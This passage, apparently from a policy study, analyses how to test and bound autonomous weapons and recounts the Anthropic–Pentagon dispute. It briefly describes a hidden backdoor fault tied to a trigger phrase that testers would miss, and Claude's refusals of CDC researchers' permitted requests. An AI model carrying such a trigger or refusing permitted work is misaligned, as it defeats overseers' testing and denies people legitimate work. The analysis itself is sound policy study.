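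Ramos's experience seems to support Lewis. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Ramos had reports from radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team that all placed the enemy in one location, and authorised the snipers and machine-gun team to fire. They wounded two Rangers. Ramos still wants people to make such decisions, but grants that software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. The commission also heard a counterexample from Kirkuk in 2004, where the squad leader Nick Ellison saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He noticed panic on one man's face and told his soldiers to hold fire, and the men turned out to be celebrating their brother's wedding.

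These cases can't establish how often people or machines err, but they show where a person adds something. Ellison had a few seconds, a direct view and information that no one had filtered. The reports Ramos received from people all agreed and were all wrong, and a machine with only those reports would probably have made the same mistake. Human error is therefore a good reason to give operators better information, but a weak reason to remove them from ground combat. Mysyshyn's claim holds either way, because an investigator can learn from a button who pressed it, but not what that person could have known.

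A brigade can test how much its operators' approval step improves targeting by having trainers mix false targets into the list that the software proposes. Suppose 10 of the 100 targets on a list are false. An operator who approves all 100 would authorize 90 correct attacks and 10 wrong ones. A second operator spends 40 seconds on each target, rejects six of the false ones and mistakenly rejects nine real ones, which leaves 81 correct attacks and four wrong ones. Only the second operator is exercising control, but this loses nine real targets and takes about 67 minutes. If the headquarters allows ten minutes for the list, or six seconds a target, it should expect the second operator to perform much like the first.

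## Showing that a system is reliable enough

Planting false targets shows a brigade how well its operators catch the machine's mistakes, but the staff also needs to know how often the machine makes them. So far the staff has only the manufacturer's claim that the drone is 95 per cent reliable. The staff has to find out what that figure measures before asking whether 95 per cent is enough.

### What the 95 per cent counts

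Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that we can only say how reliable a weapon is for a given task, in given conditions and with a given user. The ICRC stressed that reliability depends on the environment, but it also depends on the user. A rifle may jam more often in a sandy desert than in a forest, unless the marine carrying it keeps clearing out the sand. Autonomous weapons depend on more people than rifles do. Wood reckons that one robotic rifleman would need at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist, and bad work by any of them would make it less reliable.

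The staff should therefore first ask which function the figure describes. In the brigade's earlier calculation, a drone that hit 80 per cent of the vehicles it locked on to succeeded in only 48 of 100 launches.

In combat, an enemy will deliberately make conditions harder for the system. Suppose a drone mistakes a plywood tank for a real one in 5 of 100 randomly chosen scenes. An enemy who captures one of these drones and finds those five scenes will reproduce them wherever it expects an attack, and the real failure rate will be far above 5 per cent. A failure rate measured in trials where nobody tried to fool the drone is therefore closer to a best case than an average.

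People also disagree about what counts as a failure. Wood's example is an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the strongest radio source in front of it and usually can't tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter. Wood holds that if careless troops fire one where both are operating and it destroys the civilian transmitter, the missile did what its designers intended and its users were at fault. A tester could reasonably record that flight as a success, but the brigade's lawyer could not use the score to judge the risk to civilian objects.

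If only attacks on wrong objects count as failures, a drone that lands harmlessly in a field after every launch gets a perfect score. The staff therefore needs at least two figures, one for launches that hit the intended target and one for launches that hit something else.

The staff could use a claim specific enough to test, such as "In daylight over open farmland, within eight kilometres, against two named types of jammer and painted decoys, with a pilot who has had 40 hours' training, the drone attacks something other than the marked vehicle in fewer than 1 launch in 100."

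### How many flights without a failure

The simplest test is to fly the drone many times and see whether it ever fails. If it succeeds on each flight with probability R, and the flights are independent, it succeeds on n flights in a row with probability Rⁿ. The testers want a drone that is no better than R to get through by luck only rarely. If they want confidence C, say 95 per cent, they need

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

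Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(R), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of flights:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

For a reliability of 90 per cent, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.105, or 28.4, so the testers need 29 flights without a failure. The table gives the figures at 95 per cent confidence, including those for a test that allows one failure.

| Reliability to show | Flights with no failure | Flights if one failure is allowed | Days for the failure-free test, at 20 flights a day |
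|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 2 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 15 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 150 |

When the required reliability is high, the number of failure-free trials needed is roughly three divided by the highest failure rate the testers will accept.

A drone with a reliability of 90 per cent or less would pass the test less than one time in twenty. This does not mean that a drone that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being good. If twenty manufacturers each submitted a drone that was exactly 90 per cent reliable, one of them would probably pass. A single manufacturer with the same drone could also quietly start again after each failure, and in ten attempts it would have a 38 per cent chance of at least one clean run. The staff should ask for the record of every flight, including those from tests that the manufacturer abandoned.

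The test also fails many decent drones. A drone that is 95 per cent reliable has only a 23 per cent chance of getting through 29 flights without a failure, and allowing one failure in 46 flights raises that to just 32 per cent. Manufacturers can fairly complain about this, and the remedy is more test flights, which cost money.

The brigade's test report showed four wrong attacks in 100 sorties. At 95 per cent confidence, that result is consistent with true rates from about 1 to 10 per cent, so the staff can't assume the drone's true rate is 4 per cent. The brigade's earlier comparison with human pilots depended on differences much smaller than this range.

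### Flights that resemble the war

The formula works only if the flights fairly sample the situations in which the brigade will use the drone. Flying 299 times at the same parked tank on the same afternoon is closer to repeating one trial 299 times than to sampling those situations.

A system with a high average success rate can also fail often in particular conditions. Suppose testers fly 90 sorties over open fields, where the drone succeeds 98 per cent of the time, and 10 in woodland, where it succeeds half the time. The average will be about 93 per cent, but a brigade fighting in the woods will get 50. To show 90 per cent reliability separately for three kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three levels of jamming, testers would need 29 flights without a failure for each of 36 combinations, or 1,044 in all. Few can afford that many, so testers concentrate on the combinations where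 failure seems most likely or would do most harm, and the staff should ask how they chose them.

Armed forces call this kind of trial operational testing. *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, describes it as evaluating a new ship in realistic conditions and calls it critical to understanding how the ship would cope with adversaries. For the brigade's drone, realistic conditions would include working jammers, an opposing team with its own decoys and the freedom to choose its tactics, tired pilots, and remotely driven vans and buses to stand in for civilian traffic. By contrast, the Swedish test described at the start had a snowy range, a few objects and a working radio link. Even a very thorough test programme leaves out some situations, and how the drone behaves in those is a question of predictability.

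### Software that keeps changing

Testers of AI usually work from cheap methods to expensive ones. They begin with recorded footage that the developers did not use in training, because software can do well on pictures it was trained on and badly on new ones. They then run simulations, often with a digital twin, a computer model of the particular system that is updated with data from the real one. Next, they fly the drone against people trying to defeat it. Finally, a few units use it on a limited basis and report every fault.

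A simulator can run 2,995 sorties overnight, but the results show only how the software performs in the simulator. Testers can check how closely the simulator matches real flight by using it to predict the results of live flights before flying them.

The Pentagon has been slow to write these methods into its policies. In December 2025 GAO compared department-wide test policies with leading practice, which is to involve testers early, test repeatedly, use digital twins and keep asking users for feedback. The policies for buying software and urgently needed equipment included some of these practices, but those for major programmes and the faster "middle tier" route, which together account for most weapons spending, largely did not.

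An update can weaken the evidence from earlier tests. When developers retrain recognition software to recognise a new decoy, they adjust the same internal numbers that it uses to recognise everything else, so it may get worse at telling a tractor from a gun carrier. The old version's 299 failure-free flights are then weak evidence about the new one. A change to the battery display does not weaken that evidence, provided the developers can show that the recognition software is untouched.

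The brigade can't avoid this by refusing updates, because the enemy will keep changing its decoys. But if a new version arrives every month and needs 15 days of flights, pilots spend half of each month using the old one. A reasonable compromise is to run the new version overnight on the footage from all earlier flights, examine every object that only the old version got right, and then fly 29 live sorties. The replay will catch many faults but not all, because in a real flight the drone's own choices determine what its camera sees next. The 29 sorties on their own, even without a failure, would show only 90 per cent reliability.

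### Few targets among many objects

A further problem with software that proposes targets to a headquarters is that many of its proposals can be wrong even if the test figures are exactly right. Suppose it examines 1,000 objects, of which 50 are military, and it recognises 95 per cent of the military ones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 67 objects, of which 19 would not be military.

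| | Objects | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 50 | 47.5 |
| Not military | 950 | 19 |
| Total | 1,000 | 66.5 |

The software flags about 66 objects, and about 29 per cent of them (19 ÷ 66.5) are not military, even though it classifies 978.5 of the 1,000 objects correctly. Patriot's warnings in 2003 had a similar problem.

The share of flagged objects that are not military depends on where the brigade uses the software. If half the objects it examines are military, that share is only about 2 per cent. If the enemy has mostly withdrawn and 5 in 1,000 are military, it is about 81 per cent, although the software has not changed. A headquarters that came to trust the software's list during a large armoured battle would therefore be wrong to trust it as much a month later in the villages behind the front.

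To bring the share of flags that are wrong down to 5 per cent in the original example, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to about 0.26 per cent. To show this at 95 per cent confidence, they would have to test the system on about 1,140 civilian objects in a row without a false alarm. That is feasible with recorded images, if they come from the area where the brigade will fight. Some of the military objects the system flags, such as army ambulances, would still be off limits.

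### Enough compared with what?

Suppose the tests show that the drone attacks the wrong object in 2 out of 100 launches, while the brigade's pilots do so in 1.5 out of 100 and its unguided artillery in 6 out of 100 fire missions, and the ministry has set a limit of 1 out of 100. The drone is reliable enough if it only has to beat existing artillery, but not if it has to match a trained pilot or meet the ministry's limit.

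When judging whether an autonomous weapon is reliable enough, most people first compare it with a trained soldier. Amodei (2026), head of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons cannot be relied on for the critical judgement that professional troops show every day. The comparison is appealing because civilians should be no worse off when a machine replaces a soldier, and because the legal test is already what a reasonable person would have done in the attacker's place.

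Armies rarely measure their soldiers' error rates, and soldiers sometimes perform poorly in experiments. In the Australian study with the simulated gun, trainees made the right decision about a stranger holding a camera only about a third of the time, so a machine that matched them would be very unreliable. A machine with the same average error rate as soldiers could also do more harm, because a software fault affects every drone at once.

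Wood would compare people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones. A commander who shells an enemy trench makes no further judgements while the shells fall. Wood therefore thinks it is arguably acceptable for drones to clear the same trench by themselves, within a small area and a short time. This fits the duty to choose the feasible means that reduce harm to civilians.

Comparing a new weapon with existing ones can mislead if the baseline is poorly chosen. Sellers will compare their drone with unguided artillery, when the brigade may also have drones on fibre-optic cables. A better weapon can also do more harm in total if it is cheap enough to use more often. With half the wrong attacks per launch and four times the launches, the number of wrong attacks doubles. The brigade would also need about 10,800 sorties with each weapon to distinguish a wrong-attack rate of 2 per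 cent from one of 1.5 per cent, using a standard statistical test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

An absolute limit, such as one wrong attack in 100 launches, is much easier to test. The ministry can set it before the first flight, so nobody can adjust it to suit the results, and nobody has to measure the pilots' error rate. However, any particular number is partly arbitrary, since one in 1,000 may be strict over open sea but lax beside a hospital. A limit can also do harm by excluding a drone that errs in 2 launches out of 100 when the artillery it would replace errs in 6. Meeting the limit also would not make any particular attack lawful.

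The brigade would do best to set a limit on wrong attacks for each kind of area, then compare any drone that meets the limit with the best alternative in the brigade's own stores. A soldier's performance is a better standard for tasks that error counts measure poorly, such as recognising that someone is trying to surrender. If no test shows that the drone can do such a task, the staff should leave the task to a person or keep the drone away from places where it could come up.

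### The testers, and the cut to the Pentagon's test office

The manufacturer usually tests a system first and the armed service tests it next, but the manufacturer wants the sale and the service often wants the weapon. In the United States, bodies such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force and the Air Force Operational Test Center run the services' tests. A small Pentagon office that does not buy weapons itself, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), sets policy and oversees the testing of major programmes.

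In May 2025 Hegseth ordered this office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. It had employed 94 people, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He said a review had found redundant functions that no law required and that slowed the delivery of weapons. His department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The services still had their own test teams. In November 2025 he summarized the broader policy: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

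GAO examined the results in a June 2026 report. Before the order, the office was allowed 126 civilian posts but had not filled them all. Staffing fell, then partly recovered to 45 positions by September 2025, according to a summary of the findings in Military Times, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The list of programmes under the office's oversight shrank from 265 to 173 in a year, though some left for ordinary reasons, such as finished tests, cancellations and mergers. The office covered only 15 of about 110 active middle-tier programmes, and its staff feared that the services would use the middle-tier route to avoid legally required tests.

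The office's staff also told GAO that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. A drone sold on its ability to work under jamming needs testers with that expertise, though a cheap drone for one brigade would probably never reach the office's list. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it had not found a fielded weapon with a fault that the office had missed.

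The argument for the cut is that delay also kills soldiers, especially when the enemy changes its equipment every few weeks. That is a good reason to test faster and in smaller steps, which GAO lists among its leading practices, but a weaker reason to remove the testers who have the least stake in a system passing.

According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), Congress may need to consider whether to explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programmes, and whether the Pentagon should have its own store of digital test data, which a contractor now manages. The Pentagon's testing office was still analysing its workload and staffing in June 2026. In August, after the office had removed its annual reports from its public website, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth demanding answers. By then the office's staff had been cut by about 74 per cent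 and its budget by nearly 80 per cent, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Readers now need a Pentagon access card to see the reports, although the law requires the office to publish them online.

A defence official said adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from the reports. This worry is reasonable because a list of the decoys that fool a drone would be very useful to anyone making decoys. But the office could publish its verdict on a weapon and keep such details secret.

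### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who judges

In 2026 a dispute over who may judge a system's reliability reached the American courts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's large language model, since 2024. A large language model is software trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions and carry out tasks. The terms for the Department of War always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

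Anthropic gave reliability as its reason on weapons, with Amodei writing on 26 February 2026 that frontier AI systems (the most capable ones) are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not rule out such weapons permanently, because he thought they might prove critical to national defence. He said the department had not accepted an offer to work together on making them more reliable. His statement does not specify a task, an error rate or a threshold, so outsiders cannot check it as a military staff could check a claim about a drone. It also concerned the models available that month, and later models would need their own tests. In April the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) noted that the department was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in an autonomous weapon, so field experience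 could not settle the matter.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* reported. He still demanded the use of Claude for "all lawful purposes". So the two sides nearly agreed about what Claude should do that year, but disagreed about who would decide when it was ready for more. Two days earlier, Hegseth had told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that the department had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

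Neither Anthropic nor the department had all the evidence. Anthropic knew how it had trained the model and where it tended to fail, but it could not see the department's prompts and did not take part in its evaluations. The department knew the missions and the enemy. According to the court, the department and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before use, with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with those of people and with model baselines. A new version completely replaces the old one and goes through the tests again, as an update should.

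Anthropic feared that the model would do something terrible, while the department feared that it would refuse to do something necessary. The department's evidence included refusals in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, where Claude declined some researchers' requests. The district court found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. A refusal in the middle of an operation could still lead to deaths, so tests should cover refusals as much as wrong attacks.

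On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. Formal designations followed under two laws, and the courts have split over them. In August the district court in California found one designation unlawful, partly because the law behind it concerns sabotage by an adversary, and partly because the court judged that the government was retaliating for the company's public criticism.

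On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, the law behind this designation, does not require bad intent, and found the department's worry about refusals during operations reasonable. The dissenting judge thought both laws required malice. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing. The designation remains in force, and defence contractors must comply with it. Neither ruling decided whether Claude is reliable enough for a weapon.

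The appeals court also gave weight to Anthropic's role in training the model, since the company could in theory supply altered versions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The district court had pointed out that the record did not explain why the government's tests would miss a hidden fault. Ordinary tests could miss one. If a fault appears in one prompt in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, and a saboteur could tie the fault to a phrase that no tester would type. But testing has these limits for every supplier's model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box".

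Supporters of the Pentagon argue that a commander cannot plan around a supplier with a say in operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, wrote that a vendor who reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. They are right about some kinds of control. According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. A brigade should refuse to depend on such a call, because it would put a company inside the chain of command. But a buyer can plan for a limit fixed in the contract beforehand, or buy something else, just as it can with a manufacturer's warning not to fire a missile below a certain temperature.

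Such a warning deserves some weight because it usually costs the supplier sales, although Anthropic also had its founding principles and public reputation to consider. But it can't replace testing the model on a defined task against a stated limit, done by people who neither sell the model nor want to field it. In the Pentagon, those testers would naturally work in the office that Hegseth cut. As of April 2026, Congress had passed no law on how reliable the department's AI models must be.

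## Making a system's behaviour predictable to its commander

Even if independent tests show that a drone stays within the ministry's limit on wrong attacks, a commander who plans to launch it still has to foresee what it will do at a particular place and time. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, sets the standard at reasonable certainty about a weapon's effects in the place where someone uses it.

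The captain has to predict both how the drone will respond to a given input, such as a camera image of a tractor with its loader raised, and which inputs it will meet, such as whether any tractor will be working in the valley. A commander may know one but not the other. The Harpy, like a landmine, responds in a known way to whatever triggers it, but at launch nobody knows which radars will be transmitting. Over an old firing range, the staff may know that there are three wrecked tanks and a shed, but not how the software will classify the shed. Testing mostly helps predict the machine's responses, while reconnaissance and tight limits on area and time help predict the inputs.

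### Why tested systems still surprise people

Recognition software learns from examples, and can fail on scenes that differ from them in ways a person would hardly notice. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental missile-detection program trained on images taken at a slant. On images taken from almost overhead, it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, although its output indicated that it was right about 90 per cent of the time. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that trials can make this worse. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes trials in temperate Europe, it may lose accuracy in tropical places that its original training data covered.

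Software that runs on fixed rules can also fail in new surroundings. According to Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, all the onboard computer systems on eight American F-22 fighters shut down when the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Everyone knew that the aircraft would cross the line, but testing had not shown how the software would respond.

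In war, an enemy also chooses some of the system's inputs. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre describes how engineers working for the Pentagon's research agency spent six days training a detector on marines walking about. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to reach the detector without setting it off, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. They needed to know only that the engineers had trained the detector on people walking.

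Neural networks, which most recognition software now uses, are hard to predict even when no enemy is involved. Developers adjust millions of internal numbers until the output fits the examples, rather than writing rules, so nobody can tell from those numbers what the network will do with a new picture. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment with networks that recognised ordinary photographs about as well as people do. The researchers produced images that looked to people like static or wavy lines, and the networks labelled them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. A commander can guess that a tired pilot might mistake a bus for a troop carrier and plan for it, but few people would anticipate the networks' errors.

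The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns in particular that non-deterministic AI, which can give different outputs for the same input, increases unpredictability "exponentially". The ICRC gives no measurement for this, and the concern applies more to language models that write plans than to a drone's image recogniser, which usually gives the same answer for the same image. But the drone's camera will almost never record exactly the same image twice, so even a deterministic recogniser can surprise its user.

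Some systems also keep learning after deployment. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Ayeza Areej points out that a certificate describes a system at one moment and becomes less reliable once the system adapts to conditions nobody tested. An enemy can also feed it misleading data. The best-known example is a civilian one, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations. Microsoft released it in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because users had steered it into posting racist abuse. Some of those posts merely repeated what users had typed, but Microsoft had not foreseen them either.

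Areej reports two incidents from Ukraine in 2026 in which machines attacked without human approval, though neither involved learning in the field. In June, a Ukrainian drone developer claimed that ten drones cut off from their link had found and attacked Russian soldiers by themselves. In July, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. It carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, so Ukrainian commanders concluded that it had guided itself.

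A weapon that did learn in the field would also stop being interchangeable with others of its type. In *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, Scherer (2016) imagines a machine that has fought in cities in the Caucasus, where snipers often used a certain kind of house. It then fires on a similar house in Sana'a and kills ten civilians. Its commander had used the same model before without trouble, but did not know what this machine had learned. Scherer therefore thinks soldiers would need "unit familiarity" with each machine as well as "type training" on the model.

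Finally, machines that are each predictable on their own can behave unpredictably when they interact. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. According to the two federal market regulators, a fund's program was selling futures at a rate tied to recent trading volume. High-speed trading programs began passing the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Others have disputed how much the fund's program mattered, but in the regulators' account every program followed a rule that its owner understood.

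Drones that react to one another, or to the enemy's drones, could form similar loops, but testing every combination of their modes is impractical. Ten drones with four modes each have 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations, and flying each one once at 20 flights a day would take more than 140 years. Testers can skip the many combinations that would be equivalent to others, but they have to guess which those are.

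### The same classifier in a small box and a large one

Even if the software's response never changed, the commander would still have to estimate what it will meet. Suppose an area contains 0.5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre that resemble the target, that 0.25 more per square kilometre arrive every hour, and that the software takes each one for a target 2 per cent of the time. Then

expected false matches = 0.02 × area × (0.5 + 0.25 × hours)

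For 4 square kilometres and half an hour, this gives 0.02 × 4 × 0.625 = 0.05 expected false matches. For 100 square kilometres and eight hours, it gives 0.02 × 100 × 2.5 = 5, a hundred times as many. The table adds the cases in between and the chance of at least one false match if the errors are independent.

| Area | Half an hour | Eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 km² | 0.05 (5 per cent) | 0.2 (18 per cent) |
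| 100 km² | 1.25 (71 per cent) | 5 (99 per cent) |

To bring the largest mission down to 0.05 by improving the software, developers would have to cut the error rate from 2 per cent to 0.02 per cent. To confirm that rate, testers would need to see no errors across about 15,000 civilian look-alikes. Drawing a smaller box on the map requires no such testing.

The formula assumes that the weapon's sensors cover everything in the area, including anything that arrives later. The brigade's drone, flying at 20 metres a second and viewing a strip 200 metres wide, would need about seven hours to cover 100 square kilometres once, so the bottom row suits several drones or a weapon with a wider view. The formula also assumes that the vehicles are spread evenly. On market day most of them will be on one road, so the staff should use the number for that road.

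If a drone can attack only once and attacks the first match it finds, its chance of attacking the wrong object depends on the number of real targets as well as the number of false matches. Suppose reconnaissance has spotted one enemy vehicle in the small box, while ten are scattered over the large one, and the software recognises 90 per cent of them. In the small box, the drone can expect 0.9 real matches and 0.05 false ones, so if it meets them in random order, about 5 per cent of its attacks will be wrong. In the large box, it can expect 9 real matches and 5 false ones, and about 36 per cent of its attacks will be wrong.

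### What each limit costs

A weapon that searches widely is useful because its users don't need to know exactly where the enemy is. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and a pilot has to fire it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so its users need only a general idea of where radars might be. If both weapons mistake the same civilian signals for military ones, the Harpy has over 30 times as long to encounter one. A brigade that limits its drone to searching four square kilometres for half an hour has to find the enemy some other way first, as with the HARM.

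It can also limit the number of attacks. A drone that carries several missiles could repeat the same mistake until it runs out of them, while a single-use drone can make it only once. Scharre adds that a force can send a reusable drone on patrol before any fighting starts, so its software could start the fighting.

Restricting the drone to targets that are military by nature helps with both kinds of foresight, since a tank will still be a military target eight hours after launch and is harder than a lorry to confuse with civilian traffic. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that armed forces already use most such weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians. But the restriction could deprive the brigade of many targets. If 60 per cent of enemy vehicles are pickups and commercial lorries,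 the drone can attack only the other 40 per cent, and the enemy will soon move more of its supplies into lorries.

Freezing the software for a whole mission stops it from learning behaviour that was never tested. The rolling text of the GGE on LAWS asked states to ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. The word "significantly" leaves room for argument, since a developer could describe a slightly wider target profile as insignificant. A complete freeze is easier to check, but frozen software can't adapt when the enemy changes its camouflage. If a drone locks on to 75 per cent of vehicles in the first week after an update and loses 5 points in each later week, a brigade that updates every four weeks gets an average of 67.5 per cent, and one that updates every eight weeks gets 57.5. The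 practical course is to retrain at a base between missions and give every drone the same tested version.

An automatic shutdown ends the attack when the drone leaves its operating envelope, the range of conditions for which testers have approved it. Boulanin and colleagues report that some weapons in service already deactivate themselves, cancel the mission or self-destruct when this happens. The exchange had a similar safeguard in 2010, which paused futures trading for five seconds. Prices recovered soon after trading resumed.

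A drone can easily measure its position, its height, the wind and the time since launch. Detecting that a picture is unlike the training data is much harder, because a network can give a high confidence score to an image of pure static. In the brigade's earlier calculation, 100 sorties produce 48 successes and four wrong attacks. If a monitor stops three of the wrong attacks and a tenth of the good ones, successes fall to 43.2, or 1.6 lost for each wrong attack avoided. Most staffs would accept that. But an enemy who finds out what triggers the shutdown can trigger it on purpose, with smoke or a false navigation signal. A gun that protects a camp from rockets should alert a person and keep running within narrower limits instead of shutting down.

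Self-deactivation disarms weapons that reach their time limit without finding a target. Amended Protocol II to the CCW sets a measurable standard for mines. It requires that at least 90 per cent of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines destroy themselves within 30 days, and that a backup leave no more than one in 1,000 working after 120 days. For drones the periods would be minutes or hours, but a fault in the timer matters just as much. If 1,000 drones land unused and 2 per cent fail to disarm, 20 live warheads remain where civilians may find them. The military disadvantage is that the weapon cannot close a road for long, and an enemy who knows the time limit can wait it out. A drone that disarms without destroying itself also gives the enemy a copy to study.

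### Two hundred copies of one mistake

All these limits apply to one drone at a time. Scharre argues that armed forces must also consider what happens if every weapon of a type fails at once, since copies of the same software have the same flaws. Thousands of soldiers, by contrast, are very unlikely to make the same error on the same day.

Suppose a division launches 200 drones, each with a 2 per cent chance of attacking a wrong object. If the errors are independent, the division should expect four wrong attacks, and the chance of more than ten is well under 1 per cent. Now suppose there is instead a 2 per cent chance that all 200 drones make the same error, for example because a new kind of roof rack makes the region's buses look like targets. The expected number of wrong attacks is still four, but there is a 98 per cent chance of none and a 2 per cent chance of 200. Trials that test one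 drone at a time would show the same error rate in both cases.

People also need time to notice a fault. If the division launches 40 drones an hour, and it takes 20 minutes to review the footage of the first wrong attack, 15 to suspect the software and 10 to reach every crew, the division will launch another 30 drones in those 45 minutes. The crews cannot recall those already out of contact. A civilian case shows how far a fault can spread in a similar time. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

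Scharre's argument is strong, but human diversity offers less protection when people work from the same screen. Ten pilots relying on one recogniser's boxes may fail together, as Baker and colleagues' volunteers tended to when wrong cues appeared instantly. Scharre's contrast between machines and people is clearest when the people look for themselves.

A division can launch five drones, assess the results and then launch the rest, but this gives up surprise and the numbers needed to swamp a defence. It can also require two separately developed recognisers to identify a target before an attack. If each recognises 90 per cent of real targets and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for targets, and their errors are independent, together they accept 81 per cent of real targets and 0.04 per cent of civilian vehicles. However, developers tend to train on similar pictures, so the errors may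 overlap. If half of each recogniser's false identifications are shared, together they still accept about 1 per cent of civilian vehicles.

Letting each drone learn separately would also produce variety, but of a kind that no commander could keep track of.

### Should states prohibit unpredictable weapons?

The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and Anews reported that it repeated the call after the November 2026 conference. Its legal argument starts from a rule of customary law that already bans weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. In the ICRC's view, users who cannot understand, predict or explain a weapon's output cannot aim it, so using it amounts to blind firing. It reaches the same conclusion about weapons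 whose functioning can change after an attack has begun. It thinks swarms with emergent behaviour would probably break the rule too, since their users could foresee the effects only as probabilities.

The ICRC also holds that each strike is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody makes the legal judgement afterwards. It therefore requires commanders to ensure, on activation, that every possible strike would be lawful. Read literally, this would rule out even the half-hour mission over four square kilometres, which has a 5 per cent chance of a false match. The ICRC softens this requirement by asking commanders to account for "reasonably foreseeable" changes. The softer version still rules out the eight-hour mission over 100 square kilometres, because a false match is almost certain and the staff can work this out in advance.

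When the ICRC first proposed banning unpredictable autonomous weapons in 2021, Scharre told Defense One (2021) to expect a dispute over which weapons count as unpredictable. The ICRC's own wording is inconsistent on this point. Its 2026 paper refers in one place to weapons that people cannot understand, predict "or" explain, and in another to effects that they cannot understand, predict "and" explain. A strict reading would ban a neural network that has performed consistently in thousands of trials at sea if nobody can explain it, while a lenient reading would allow it because people can predict what it will do.

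Predicting effects is the better test, because effects are what harm civilians. Explanations matter as evidence, because knowing why the network works at sea gives a staff some basis for judging whether it will work in a harbour, which a test score alone does not.

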